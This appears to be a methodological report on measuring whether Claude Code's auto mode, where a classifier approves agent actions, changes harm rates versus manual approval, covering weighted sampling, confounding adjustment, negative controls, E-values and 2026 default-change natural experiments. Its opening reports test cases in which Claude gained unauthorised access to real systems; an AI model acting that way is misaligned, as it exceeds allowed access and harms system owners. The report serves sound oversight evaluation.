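The analyst should begin with a complete list of sessions in each mode, including those that no system flagged. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how a search can miss relevant records. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. The search left out a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. That set contained a fourth case, which more careful grading of the original transcripts could not have found. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million selected. This review found no other cases as serious.

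The analyst draws random samples of both flagged and unflagged sessions from the complete list, giving each session a known chance of selection. Flagged sessions should have a higher chance because they contain more harm. The analyst must then weight the results by counting each session as 1 divided by its chance of selection.

Suppose a mode has 100,000 sessions, of which a pipeline flagged 2,000. Reviewers read 500 of the flagged sessions and find 20 harmful ones, then read 2,000 of the other 98,000 and find one. Each flagged session they read represents 4 sessions, and each unflagged one represents 49. The estimate is 20 × 4 + 1 × 49 = 129 harmful sessions, or 0.13%. Without weights, the estimate would be 21 out of 2,500, or 0.84%. The one harmful unflagged session contributes more than a third of the weighted estimate, and the 95% interval for the unflagged group runs from 1 to about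 270 harmful sessions. Estimating rare harm precisely would require reading far more sessions. The analyst can reduce the uncertainty by sampling more heavily from unflagged sessions with risky features, such as commands that reached outside the project, as long as every session keeps some chance of selection.

Graders should not know which mode the user chose. The analyst can remove the mode's name, the approval clicks and the block messages, and show only what the user had asked for and what the agent tried to do. Graders first rate severity and authorisation. A different grader then uses the full record to decide whether the action ran and what damage followed. Graders may still guess auto mode from long runs without interruption, but grading short excerpts of similar length helps.

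With a model grader, the analyst can test for bias directly by submitting the same excerpt twice, once with an approval click added and once without. If the authorisation rating changes, the click caused the change, because everything else was identical.

People should then check a random sample of the model's grades in each mode, including sessions it marked as harmless. At least two people should independently grade each sampled session, so the analyst can see where the definitions are unclear. The analyst calculates the model's error rate separately for each mode, and for each level of severity if there are enough cases.

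The results should show attempts and damage at every level of severity, not only above one cut-off. Among the 16,118 episodes that Tang and colleagues found, the model rated 1,361 as causing easily reversible damage and 11 as causing damage that was hard to reverse. Five of those 11 affected external systems, compared with about 3% of the easily reversible cases. A mode could improve its overall rate by greatly reducing the common, easily reversible damage, without reducing the few events that people most want to prevent.

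## Adjust for recorded differences, then test what remains

Even if harm is counted the same way in every mode, the people and tasks will differ between modes. Analysts can adjust for recorded differences by comparing auto mode sessions with similar manual sessions. They can't adjust for unrecorded differences, but they can test for signs of them and calculate how large they would have to be to explain the result.

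### Stratification and standardisation

The simplest method, stratification, compares the modes separately within each kind of work. In the earlier invented example, auto mode looked about twice as safe overall. But it had a higher harm rate than manual approval within routine work (3 harms per 10,000 sessions, compared with 2) and within production work (60, compared with 40).

Standardisation combines these results into one rate per mode, using the same mix of work for both:

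standardised rate = sum over kinds of work of (share of that work in the chosen mix × the mode's harm rate in that work).

If the two modes have equal numbers of sessions, production work makes up 25% of all sessions, halfway between its 40% share under manual approval and its 10% share in auto mode. The standardised rates per 10,000 sessions are then

- manual approval: 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 40 = 11.5
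- auto mode: 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 60 = 17.25.

After adjustment, auto mode has 1.5 times the harm rate of manual approval, the same ratio as within each kind of work. The right mix of work to use in the adjustment depends on which effect the analyst wants to estimate.

| Mix of work | Share of production work | Manual approval | Auto mode | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 25% | 11.5 | 17.25 | +5.75 |
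| Sessions that ran in auto mode | 10% | 5.8 | 8.7 | +2.9 |
| Sessions that ran under manual approval | 40% | 17.2 | 25.8 | +8.6 |

The second row estimates the effect of auto mode on the sessions whose users chose it, and the third estimates the effect of moving the manual sessions to auto mode. The extra harm is three times as large in the third row, although the ratio is 1.5 throughout. If auto mode were safer for routine work but more dangerous for production work, even the direction of the effect could depend on the mix of work, so a study should also publish the rates for each kind.

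### Three assumptions behind every adjusted figure

An adjusted difference equals the effect of the mode only under three assumptions.

The comparison requires **no unmeasured confounding**, meaning that among sessions with the same recorded characteristics X, the mode people used is unrelated to how much harm would occur under either mode. In symbols, (Y(auto), Y(manual)) is independent of the mode, given X. In the example, production sessions under manual approval must be no more dangerous by nature than production sessions in auto mode. Nobody can confirm this from the logs, because they show each session in only one mode.

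**Overlap.** Every kind of session must have some chance of running in either mode, so 0 < P(auto | X) < 1. Sessions with Opus 4.5 don't meet this condition, because auto mode doesn't support that model. The analyst can't learn from manual Opus 4.5 sessions, however many there are, how they would have gone in auto mode. The analyst should exclude them and state that the result doesn't apply to them.

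**Each mode must be well defined.** The harm recorded for an auto mode session must be the harm that auto mode, as the study defines it, would produce in that session. Manual approval is a problem because it includes both users who read every command and users whose standing rules let most commands through. One session's mode must also not affect harm in another session. This assumption fails if an agent in auto mode deletes a shared database table and a colleague's manually approved script then corrupts customer records because the table is missing.

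### Matching and propensity scores

Stratification becomes impractical as the number of characteristics grows. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 kinds of session, and most of these would contain no serious harm in either mode.

Matching avoids some of this by pairing each auto mode session with one or more manual sessions that have similar characteristics. The analyst then compares harm between the matched groups. Because the manual sessions are chosen to resemble the auto mode ones, the result estimates auto mode's effect on the sessions that used it. The analyst drops auto mode sessions without a close match, so the estimate describes a narrower group.

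Close matches become scarce when there are many characteristics, so analysts often match on the propensity score, e(X), the probability that a session with characteristics X runs in auto mode. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin proved in 1983 that if adjusting for all of X removes confounding, adjusting for this single number does too.

The propensity score can also supply weights. Each auto mode session counts as 1/e(X) sessions, and each manual session as 1/(1 − e(X)). Suppose the example has 10,000 sessions in each mode:

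| Kind of session | Number | Chance of the mode it ran in | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, auto mode | 9,000 | 0.6 | 1.67 | 15,000 |
| Production, auto mode | 1,000 | 0.2 | 5 | 5,000 |
| Routine, manual approval | 6,000 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 15,000 |
| Production, manual approval | 4,000 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 5,000 |

After weighting, production work makes up 25% of each group, and the harm rates are again 17.25 and 11.5. Standardisation and weighting give the same rates here because both use the same two categories. They can differ when the analyst has to model the harm rates or the propensity scores.

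Weighting becomes unstable when one mode was rarely used for a given kind of session. If only 1 production session in 100 ran in auto mode, each auto-mode session would count as 100 sessions, and a single accident could determine the result. *Effect of Nirmatrelvir/Ritonavir (Paxlovid) on Hospitalization among Adults with COVID-19*, a study of records from 33 American sites, used matching instead of weighting partly for this reason.

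### Doubly robust estimation

Standardisation with many characteristics needs a model that predicts harm, and weighting needs a model that predicts which mode people use. Doubly robust estimation combines the two models, and its result is right in large samples if at least one of them is right.

Let m(X) be the predicted harm rate in auto mode for a session with characteristics X, and let A be 1 if the session ran in auto mode and 0 otherwise. The estimated harm rate if every session ran in auto mode is the average, over all sessions, of

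m(X) + (A / e(X)) × (Y − m(X)).

The first part is the prediction. The second part is the prediction errors from the sessions that ran in auto mode, weighted to represent all sessions.

Suppose the harm model wrongly predicts 40 harms per 10,000 production sessions in auto mode, when the true figure is 60. Its average prediction is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 40 = 12.25. The weighted errors add 0.25 × 20 = 5, which brings the estimate to the correct 17.25. If instead the harm model were right and the propensity model wrong, the errors would average zero, so the faulty weights would not bias the estimate.

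Double machine learning applies this approach with flexible models for both predictions. It fits the models on one part of the data and applies them to another, so that they don't memorise the sessions they will be used on. But flexible models don't make up for missing information. If developers use manual approval when a job worries them, and no field records the worry, the estimate can be wrong even if both models fit the recorded data perfectly.

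### Which variables to leave out

A variable that the mode can affect, such as the length of a session or the number of actions in it, doesn't belong in the adjustment, because adjusting for it can remove part of the mode's effect. Suppose developers run the same number of sessions on the same tasks in each mode, and harm depends only on length, at 2 per 10,000 short sessions and 12 per 10,000 long ones. Under manual approval, 20% of sessions are long. Auto mode keeps the agent working, so 60% of its sessions are long. The overall harm rate is then 4 per 10,000 sessions under manual approval and 8 per 10,000 in auto mode. In this invented example, auto mode doubles the harm rate, but comparing sessions of equal length would show no difference between the modes.

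Adjustment can also create a difference where none exists. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, and in both modes harm occurs in 10 per 10,000 sessions with hard tasks and 2 per 10,000 with easy ones. Both modes then have 6 harms per 10,000 sessions overall. Suppose also that under manual approval only hard tasks lead to long sessions, while in auto mode every session is long. Among long sessions, the rate is 10 per 10,000 under manual approval, because those sessions all involve hard tasks, but still 6 in auto mode. An analyst who had no record of difficulty and compared only long sessions would wrongly conclude that auto mode prevents 40% of harm.

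*Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs* (Trang, Bazelier and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mistake in research on whether COVID-19 vaccines cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Some studies excluded people who caught COVID-19 during the study period. But vaccination makes infection less likely, and the season affects both infection and myocarditis, so excluding these people could introduce bias.

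Variables that affect only the choice of mode, such as a liking for keyboard shortcuts, are usually better left out too. Adjusting for them removes variation in mode use that is unrelated to risk. Any unrecorded confounders then account for more of the remaining variation, which can worsen the bias.

The repository and the user's first request are still good variables to adjust for. Adjusting for past experience needs more care, because the modes used in earlier sessions may have affected it.

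### Comparing users with themselves

Some people use both modes, so an analyst can compare each person's auto mode sessions with their own manual sessions. This controls for every trait that stays constant, such as general skill or caution, even if no one recorded it. Trang and colleagues describe how drug researchers similarly compare periods when a patient was taking a drug with periods when the same patient wasn't.

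Comparing users with themselves doesn't account for why they switched modes on a particular day. Penicillin has no established link with blood clots, yet Trang and colleagues cite a study in which it appeared harmful even when patients served as their own controls. People take penicillin when they have a respiratory infection, and the infection raises the risk of a clot.

Developers who switch to manual approval before working on production create the same problem. If a developer uses manual approval for all production work and auto mode for everything else, and production work is 20 times as risky, then manual approval will look 20 times as dangerous in that developer's records even if the mode makes no difference. Comparing sessions by the same user in the same repository would help, but it would not account for a deadline or a particularly delicate change.

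These designs also assume that harm doesn't affect which mode the person uses next. Suppose someone plans to spend ten weeks in auto mode and then ten under manual approval, but has an accident in the second week of auto mode and switches at once. Their record then shows one accident in two weeks of auto mode and none in eighteen weeks of manual approval. If many users react this way, auto mode will look more dangerous than it is. Users who never switch contribute nothing to the comparison, so the result may not apply to them.

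### When the mode changes over time

Suppose a developer has a near miss in auto mode in the first week and uses manual approval in the second. The near miss is a confounder for the second week, because it can make the developer choose a more cautious mode and may also be a sign that their work is risky. But auto mode may also have caused the near miss. Adjusting for it in the usual way would then remove part of the effect of the first week's mode, while ignoring it would leave the second week confounded.

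Marginal structural models, which the epidemiologist James Robins developed in the 1990s, solve this problem with weights. In each period, the analyst estimates the probability that a user would be in the mode they actually used, given everything recorded up to that point. The user's weight is 1 divided by the product of these probabilities:

weight = 1 / (P(mode in week 1 | history) × P(mode in week 2 | history) × …).

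Say a user had an 80% chance of starting in auto mode and, after a near miss, a 25% chance of staying there. If the user stays, their weight is 1 / (0.8 × 0.25) = 5. The weighted user represents similar people who left auto mode after a near miss, so the analyst can compare sequences of modes without holding the near miss constant.

This is the method for estimating the effect of staying in a mode for a whole month. It still requires a record of whatever made people switch modes, and the weights can quickly become extreme. Someone who made ten choices, each with a 50% chance, would have a weight of 1,024. Analysts reduce the problem by using longer periods and putting the overall probability of each mode in the numerator of the weight.

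### How often adjustment recovers an experimental answer

Researchers can test these methods where a randomised experiment has already measured the effect. They analyse the data as if there had been no randomisation, then compare the result with the experiment's. Such tests have produced very different results in studies of online advertising and of medicines.

*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) uses 563 Facebook advertising experiments from late 2019 and early 2020. Some tested several campaigns or strategies, and most measured several outcomes, giving 1,673 effects. Facebook had randomly split each advertiser's audience into a test group, which could see the ad, and a control group, which could not. In the median experiment, 77% of the test group saw the ad.

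To estimate the ad's effect as an analyst without an experiment would, Gordon and colleagues set aside the control group and compared people in the test group who saw the ad with those who didn't. They adjusted for more than 5,000 characteristics, including age, interests, past purchases and Facebook's own prediction of how each person would respond. One analysis grouped people into 100 bands by propensity score, and the other used double machine learning. The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which the ad increased an outcome among people who saw it.

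| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity-score bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Adjusting with double machine learning gave an estimate closer to the truth than the raw comparison did in about four-fifths of cases. But it removed at least 80% of the bias in only about a fifth to two-fifths of cases, depending on the outcome, and the adjusted estimate differed significantly from the experiment's in about three-quarters of cases.

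Gordon and colleagues conclude that the main problem was the data. Whether someone sees an ad depends on how often they visit Facebook and on an auction among advertisers each time they do. Facebook doesn't keep most of the details of those auctions, so even a very flexible model couldn't reconstruct why one person saw the ad and a similar person didn't.

Studies of medicines have done better. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the results of RCT-DUPLICATE, which imitated 32 drug trials using American insurance claims. For each trial, the team registered the protocol before looking at the results, then compared people starting one drug with people starting another, matched on a propensity score built from more than 100 characteristics.

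The correlation between the trials' estimates and the imitations' estimates was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The imitation's estimate fell inside the trial's 95% confidence interval in 66% of cases. The correlation was 0.93 among the 16 trials whose design the team could copy closely and 0.53 among the other 16. The team drew this distinction after seeing the results, so these two figures are weaker evidence than the overall correlation.

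Individual trials show where adjustment works and where it fails. Below, a hazard ratio under 1 means fewer bad outcomes with the drug being tested.

| Trial | Before adjustment | After adjustment | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER (diabetes drug, heart disease) | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| ONTARGET (blood-pressure drugs) | 0.68 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| IMPACT (lung-disease treatment) | 1.22 | 1.13 | 0.85 |

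For LEADER, adjustment removed most of the error. For ONTARGET, it removed about half, leaving an apparent benefit that the trial did not find. For IMPACT, the adjusted analysis found harm where the trial found benefit, and neither confidence interval included 1. Unlike ordinary patients, some patients in IMPACT had to stop their existing treatment when the trial began, which can make symptoms flare up. The imitation and the trial may therefore have measured different effects. Wang and Schneeweiss caution that such design differences, chance and remaining confounding are hard to separate.

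Heyard and colleagues, in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, found that three features explained much of the disagreement in the same project: treatment that began in hospital, where insurance claims don't record drugs; existing treatment that stopped at randomisation; and effects that took a long time to appear.

RCT-DUPLICATE may give too favourable a picture, because the team chose trials that seemed possible to imitate, with the important confounders on record. A separate review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), covered 106 pairs of trials and imitations from 49 studies. The correlation between their results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the closer imitations. Observational estimates were only 3% lower on average, but in 17% of pairs the two estimates differed by a factor of more than about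 1.4. Good agreement on average therefore gives little assurance about any single study. All these imitations were also done after the trial had published its results, and only 35% of the studies had a public protocol, so some researchers could have adjusted their choices until the answers matched.

### Why the results differ, and where mode logs fit

Insurance claims contain many of the diagnoses and earlier treatments that lead a doctor to choose one drug over another, but Facebook's records lacked much of what determined who saw an ad. The drug studies also compared people who had all just started a treatment, often for the same condition, whereas someone who didn't see an ad may not have been online.

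When an effect is small, as with an ad that raises purchases by 5%, even mild confounding can produce an error larger than the effect. For purchases, the median error of double machine learning was 57 percentage points, enough to turn a true ratio of 1.05 into about 1.6. An error of that size could produce the ratio of 1.5 in the task-mix example even if the true ratio were 1, but it could not produce the ratio of 2.6 in Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions.

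Mode logs are probably closer to the advertising case. People switch modes with a keystroke, for reasons such as a deadline or a worrying command, and nobody records the reason as a doctor records a diagnosis. Several of the most useful fields are off by default. But the two modes are alternatives for the same job, like two drugs for the same disease, and the user's first request often shows what is at stake. A company could come closer to the drug studies by labeling its production repositories, recording its deployments and comparing people who have just started using each mode. A vendor that sees only session counts and subscription plans doesn't have the data to do this.

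### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which the true effect should be zero. If a difference between the modes appears anyway, something other than the mode must have caused it.

*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for a negative control outcome. The mode must not affect the control outcome, and the same biases must affect both the control outcome and the harm being studied. Researchers often neglect the second condition. The paper cites a review of 184 papers, only 4.3% of which explained why the biases were expected to be shared.

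The simplest negative control for a study of modes is harm before a user first adopted auto mode. For example, a study can compare people who started using auto mode in June with people who stayed with manual approval, using their harm in April and May, when everyone was using manual approval. Auto mode can't have caused a difference in those months. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* (Núñez and Matthews, 2025) describes the same approach in vaccine research, where investigators compared infections in the first two weeks after vaccination, before antibodies had formed.

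In an invented example, future auto mode users had 6 harms per 10,000 sessions in April and May, after adjustment, and other users had 10. The ratio is 0.6 before the first group had used auto mode, so the adjustment has missed some difference between the groups. If the ratio after June is 0.5, most of auto mode's apparent benefit existed before they adopted it. Dividing 0.5 by 0.6 gives a rough corrected ratio of 0.83, provided the bias stayed the same. The bias may have changed, because someone may adopt auto mode on the day they begin a less risky project.

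Plan-only work provides another control. In plan mode, the agent proposes steps before making any edits. This work rarely causes damage, so an analyst would instead count how often the plans include a dangerous step that the user didn't ask for, such as deleting a database. Counting only plans written before any command needed review keeps the classifier from affecting the result. If people who usually work in auto mode receive fewer dangerous plans, their tasks are probably less dangerous to begin with.

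Codex allows a third test because its Default and Auto-review modes treat actions inside the sandbox the same way, and no reviewer sees them. If harm from these actions differs between the modes before the agent first asks to leave the sandbox, that would suggest that the users or their tasks differ. The test is imperfect because users who expect permission requests may watch the screen more closely and stop the agent sooner.

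A control for differences in detection has to be detected in the same way as the main outcome. Núñez and Matthews discuss a study that used peptic ulcers as a control when testing whether statins cause diabetes. Doctors often find diabetes through routine blood tests, which people on statins may have more frequently, but they usually find ulcers after a patient reports symptoms. The ulcer figures could therefore look normal even if extra testing had inflated the diabetes figures. Similarly, harm that users report can't show whether an automated pipeline detects harm equally well in each mode.

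A reassuring result is often weak evidence because the control harm is rare. With 8 harmful sessions in each of two groups of equal size, the ratio is 1, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.7. The test could therefore miss a bias large enough to produce the whole gap in Anthropic's figures. The analyst should decide in advance how narrow the interval must be for a result to count as reassuring.

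Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) point out in *Negative controls* that opposing biases can also cancel out in the control. A failed control may reflect measurement error instead of confounding. RCT-DUPLICATE shows that these are practical concerns. Of its 35 control outcomes, some of which tested for a known effect instead of no effect, 29 (83%) behaved as expected. Five of the other six belonged to imitations that still agreed well with their trials. The imitation of IMPACT got the direction of the effect wrong but passed its control test.

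### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Negative controls look for signs of remaining confounding. The E-value measures how strong that confounding would need to be to explain the whole result. For a risk ratio RR greater than 1,

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

When a ratio is below 1, the analyst divides 1 by it before applying the formula, as *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains. The tutorial adds that the formula also works for odds ratios and hazard ratios when the outcome occurs in fewer than 15% of cases.

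Anthropic's figures of 6.3% and 2.4% give a ratio of 2.625, so the E-value is

2.625 + √(2.625 × 1.625) ≈ 4.7.

A single unadjusted confounder could explain the whole gap if it made harm 4.7 times as likely and were 4.7 times as common in manual sessions as in auto mode sessions. If both ratios were lower, some of the gap would remain. Anthropic reported no adjustment, so this confounder could be an ordinary characteristic such as the kind of work, the subscription plan or the model.

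A value of 4.7 may sound reassuringly high, but one association can be weaker if the other is stronger. Let a be how many times as likely harm is when the confounder is present, and b how many times as common the confounder is in manual sessions. The largest ratio it can produce by itself is

a × b / (a + b − 1).

In the task-mix example, production work is 20 times as likely to cause harm. With a = 20, b needs to be only about 2.9 to reach 2.625. Production work is also four times as common under manual approval in this example, and that difference alone makes manual approval look about three times as harmful (17.2 against 5.8 per 10,000, using manual approval's harm rates for both mixes). Anthropic's severity cut-off of 7 corresponds to harm to a production system, which routine work may hardly ever cause, so a could be even larger. As a increases, the required b falls towards 2.6. It is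 quite plausible that flagged manual sessions involved production work 2.6 times as often as flagged auto mode sessions, although Anthropic has published nothing to confirm it.

In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur recommend also reporting an E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. Anthropic gave no interval, and this E-value depends heavily on which of the possible sample sizes considered earlier is used. If 800 of 12,700 sessions were harmful in one mode and 300 of 12,700 in the other, it would be about 4.1. If the counts were 8 and 3 out of 127, the interval would include no difference, so the E-value would be 1 and no confounder would be needed to explain the result.

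They also recommend discussing specific hidden confounders and comparing the E-value with the associations of measured characteristics. For oversight modes, an analyst could calculate how much more common production work is under manual approval and how much more often production work leads to harm than other work does. If these ratios are near 3 and 20, a hidden confounder of similar strength is plausible. If every recorded characteristic has ratios below 1.5, an E-value of 4.7 is much more convincing.

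The E-value covers only confounding. It offers no protection against uneven flagging or grading, either of which could produce the gap by itself.

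## Use default changes and staged launches as evidence

Statistical adjustment fails when people choose a mode for reasons nobody recorded. Changing the default avoids part of this problem, because the company sets the date and many users work in whichever mode the product starts in. Such a change is called a natural experiment because it wasn't made for research, yet it shifts mode use for reasons largely unrelated to each user's risk.

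In 2026, Claude Code's default changed about six weeks earlier on some plans than on the others. Anthropic could use that gap to estimate how the default affects harm, but it doesn't appear to have published such an analysis. The example below uses invented harm rates to show how the company could do one.

### When the defaults changed

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview on the Team plan on 24 March 2026 and made it generally available on 10 July. Until August, people used it only if they or their administrators had chosen it. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise plans, the API and cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock kept manual approval as the default, though Anthropic planned to change that within about a month. Most of the later dates come from Anthropic's changelog (2026).

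| Date | New default | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Auto mode | Interactive sessions on Pro, Max and Team |
| 25 September | Auto mode | Interactive sessions on cloud platforms, or with telemetry off |
| 28 September | Auto mode | Terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and platform |
| 29 September | Auto mode | Scripts on cloud platforms, or with telemetry off |
| 16 October | Manual approval again | The same scripts, and scripts on fresh installations |
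| Late October | Auto mode | Most other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team |

Anthropic's sources differ slightly on when in September auto mode became the default on all plans. Its documentation gives 2.1.283 as the first version with that default. The numbering in the changelog suggests that this version was released on 25 September, three days before the entry that covers every plan. An analyst should take the date from the session records instead.

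Some sessions on the changed plans still started under manual approval after 14 August. According to Anthropic, the new default required version 2.1.228 on macOS and Linux, and 2.1.233 on Windows. It didn't apply to scripts, or to sessions that couldn't fetch feature flags, which are settings Anthropic controls from its servers. The first session after an upgrade also usually started under manual approval. People who had already set another default kept it, but those who had set it only in their personal settings file were asked once whether to switch.

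The analyst should still count all these sessions in the changed group. Sorting sessions by the mode people actually used would bring self-selection back.

### Difference-in-differences

A fall in harm after 14 August could have many causes, such as better models. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change on plans that kept the old default, which removes the effects of causes that affect everyone equally.

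| Harms per 10,000 sessions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans whose default changed | 12 | 9 | −3 |
| Other plans | 8 | 7 | −1 |

The estimate is

(9 − 12) − (7 − 8) = −2.

Harm fell by 3 points on the plans where the default changed and by 1 point on the plans where it stayed the same, so the estimated effect of the new default is a 2-point reduction. The two groups can start at different levels of harm, because a constant difference between them cancels out.

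The −2 is an average over everyone on the changed plans, so the complier effect, on people who did change mode, would be larger.

The estimate is noisy because the harms are rare and it combines the sampling error of four rates. With 100,000 graded sessions per rate, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −5.7 to +1.7, and a million per rate would narrow it to about −3.2 to −0.8. The true intervals would be wider because sessions by the same user or organisation tend to resemble each other.

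### The parallel-trends assumption

Difference-in-differences assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the new default, harm on the changed plans would have moved by the same amount as harm on the other plans. In the example, harm on the changed plans would have fallen from 12 to 11.

The analyst can't observe what would have happened without the new default, but can check whether the groups moved together before it. A gap between them of 4 harms per 10,000 sessions in every month from April to July would be reassuring. If the gap had instead shrunk steadily from 7 in April to 4 in July, it would probably have reached 3 in August anyway, and the new default would explain only half of the apparent effect.

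The analyst can also pretend that the default changed on an earlier date, such as 14 June, and repeat the calculation. The result should be close to zero. But if each rate is based on 100,000 sessions, this placebo estimate would have a standard error of about 2, as large as the effect.

The parallel-trends assumption also depends on whether changes are measured in absolute or percentage terms. A fall from 8 to 7 is one harm per 10,000 sessions, or 12.5%. If harm on the changed plans would have fallen by the same percentage, it would have reached 10.5 instead of 11, and the effect would be −1.5. When two groups start at different levels and rates are changing, their trends can't be parallel on both scales. The analyst should choose one scale before seeing the results and report the other as a check.

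Finally, the comparison is valid only if people don't react before the default changes. Anthropic announced the new default on 7 August, and some users probably switched that week. The baseline period should therefore end on 6 August.

### What else changed around the launch

Anthropic made many other changes to Claude Code that summer. A change that affected both groups equally would cancel out, but several affected one group more than the other.

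| Date | Change | Who it affected most |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July | Opus 5 became the default Opus model | Plans that already used Opus by default, such as Max |
| 7 August | Charges for the classifier ended | Pro, Max and Team |
| 13 August | Most helper agents began to run in the background by default | Interactive sessions generally |
| 17 August | Sessions began to resume by themselves when a usage limit reset | Subscribers with usage limits |
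| 26 August | Permission prompts for shell commands began to offer a switch to auto mode | People still under manual approval |
| 28 August | Opus 5 became the default model | Enterprise plans billed by seat |
| 19 September | Charges for the classifier ended | Enterprise, API and cloud platforms |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 replaced Opus 5, and the default model changed from Sonnet to Opus | Pro and Team Standard, for the change from Sonnet |

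The models could bias the estimate in either direction. If Opus 5 makes fewer serious mistakes, including early July in the baseline would make some of the new model's benefit on Max look like an effect of auto mode. Extending the follow-up period past 28 August would make auto mode look less beneficial, because harm would then decrease on Enterprise plans too.

A comparison that avoids most of these changes has to use a baseline from 25 July to 6 August and a follow-up from 14 to 25 August. Each period is shorter than two weeks, which may be too short to measure rare harms. The follow-up still includes the 17 August change, which could let subscribers' agents work unattended for longer.

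The end of charges is harder to control for, because it took effect on the changed plans one week before the new default. The analysis can estimate the effect of the whole launch, but it can't reliably separate people who switched because auto mode was the default from those who switched because it no longer cost extra. The days from 7 to 13 August offer a rough check, although the announcement may also have led people to switch.

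The differences between Enterprise customers and individual subscribers can change over time. For example, a company might freeze deployments during the August holidays while hobbyists keep working. The comparison customers were also increasingly adopting auto mode by choice. Anthropic let users of Bedrock and two other cloud platforms opt in from early June, and Enterprise administrators could already make auto mode their organisation's default.

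A closer comparison group might be Team organisations whose administrators had pinned manual approval before the announcement. Their plan also changed, they had access to the same models, and they stopped paying for the classifier on the same day. They may be unusually cautious, but that matters only if it causes their harm rate to follow a different trend.

The launch may also have attracted new users. Suppose people on the changed plans ran a million sessions before the launch, with 12 harms per 10,000. Afterwards, the same people run another million at the same rate, and new users add 500,000 simpler sessions with 3 harms per 10,000. The overall rate falls from 12 to 9 per 10,000 although nobody has become safer. This would account for the whole fall of 3 in the example. To avoid this problem, the analyst can follow only people who were active before 7 August and count their harms per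 user.

A change in the safety pipeline could have the same effect. If the true rate stayed at 20 per 10,000 but the pipeline's sensitivity on the changed plans dropped from 60% to 45%, the recorded rate would fall from 12 to 9 per 10,000. Regrading random samples from both periods with one fixed grader would remove this problem, if the transcripts still exist.

Anthropic may also be unable to grade enough sessions in the comparison group. Business customers share their data only if they opt in, so the plans that kept the old default probably have the fewest usable transcripts.

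### Interrupted time series

If no suitable comparison group exists, an analyst can compare the changed plans with their own past. An interrupted time series fits a trend to the period before a launch, extends it past the launch and measures how far the actual rates depart from it. A common model is

harm in week t = a + b × t + c × after + d × (weeks since launch) × after,

where "after" is 0 before the launch and 1 from then on. The coefficient b is the earlier weekly trend, c is the immediate jump at launch, and d is the change in slope.

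Suppose the harm rate had been falling by 0.2 per 10,000 sessions each week and was 12 per 10,000 in the last week before launch. The model would predict 11.8 for the next week. If the observed rate were 9.8, the immediate effect would be −2 per 10,000.

The method requires that the old trend would have continued without the change, and that nothing else affecting harm or its measurement changed at the same time. Claude Code's launch fits these conditions poorly. The change to helper agents came one day earlier, and weekly data can't separate their effects. Opus 5 had arrived only three weeks before, leaving little time to establish a trend with that model. The method would work better for a default that changed when little else did, after a long period of stable measurement.

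### The default or app version as an instrument

The methods so far estimate the effect of the launch. To estimate the effect of auto mode itself, an analyst can use an instrument, something that shifts which mode people use but has no other connection with harm. Dividing the instrument's effect on harm by its effect on mode use gives the complier effect.

Both the new default and the app version could serve as instruments, because sessions on versions older than 2.1.228 kept manual approval. The table compares them on the conditions an instrument must meet.

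| Condition | New default | App version |
|---|---|---|
| It changes mode use substantially | Probably | Probably, among people on the changed plans after 14 August |
| It is unrelated to users' underlying risk | Only if trends on the plans were parallel | Doubtful, since people who update promptly may work differently |
| It affects harm only through the mode | Only if other launch changes had no separate effect | Doubtful, since new versions change many other features |
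| It pushes nobody the opposite way | Mostly, though a few may have pinned manual approval in response | The same |

If the instrument barely changes which mode people use, the analyst divides by a number close to zero, which greatly magnifies even a small bias in the harm estimate.

Comparing people on the same version would remove the other differences between releases. From version 2.1.228 to 2.1.232, the new default applied on macOS and Linux but not on Windows. Using only those versions, an analyst could compare how harm changed after 14 August on Windows with how it changed on macOS and Linux. But version 2.1.233 seems to have come out on the same day, so the comparison would depend on people who were slow to update.

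Under the upgrade rule, someone who upgraded from an old version after the launch would usually start the first session under manual approval and the next in auto mode. The analyst could compare these two sessions, and use upgrades from before August to measure how first and second sessions normally differ. Each person contributes only one pair of sessions, so the comparison would work better for frequent outcomes, such as dangerous attempts, than for rare ones, such as serious damage.

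### Launches at several dates

When groups change at different times, analysts have often used a regression called two-way fixed effects:

harm of group i in period t = group effect + period effect + β × (1 if the new default applies, otherwise 0).

The group effects account for constant differences between plans, and the period effects account for changes that affect everyone. β is meant to be the effect of the default, but it can be misleading when that effect grows or shrinks over time.

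In the next invented example, harm would have stayed at 12 and 8 without the new default.

| Harms per 10,000 sessions | July | Early September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans that changed in August | 12 | 10 | 5 |
| Plans that changed in late September | 8 | 8 | 6 |

The new default reduces harm by 2 in each group at first, and by 7 on the August plans once people have learned to use auto mode well. But the regression gives β = +0.5, which would mean the default increased harm.

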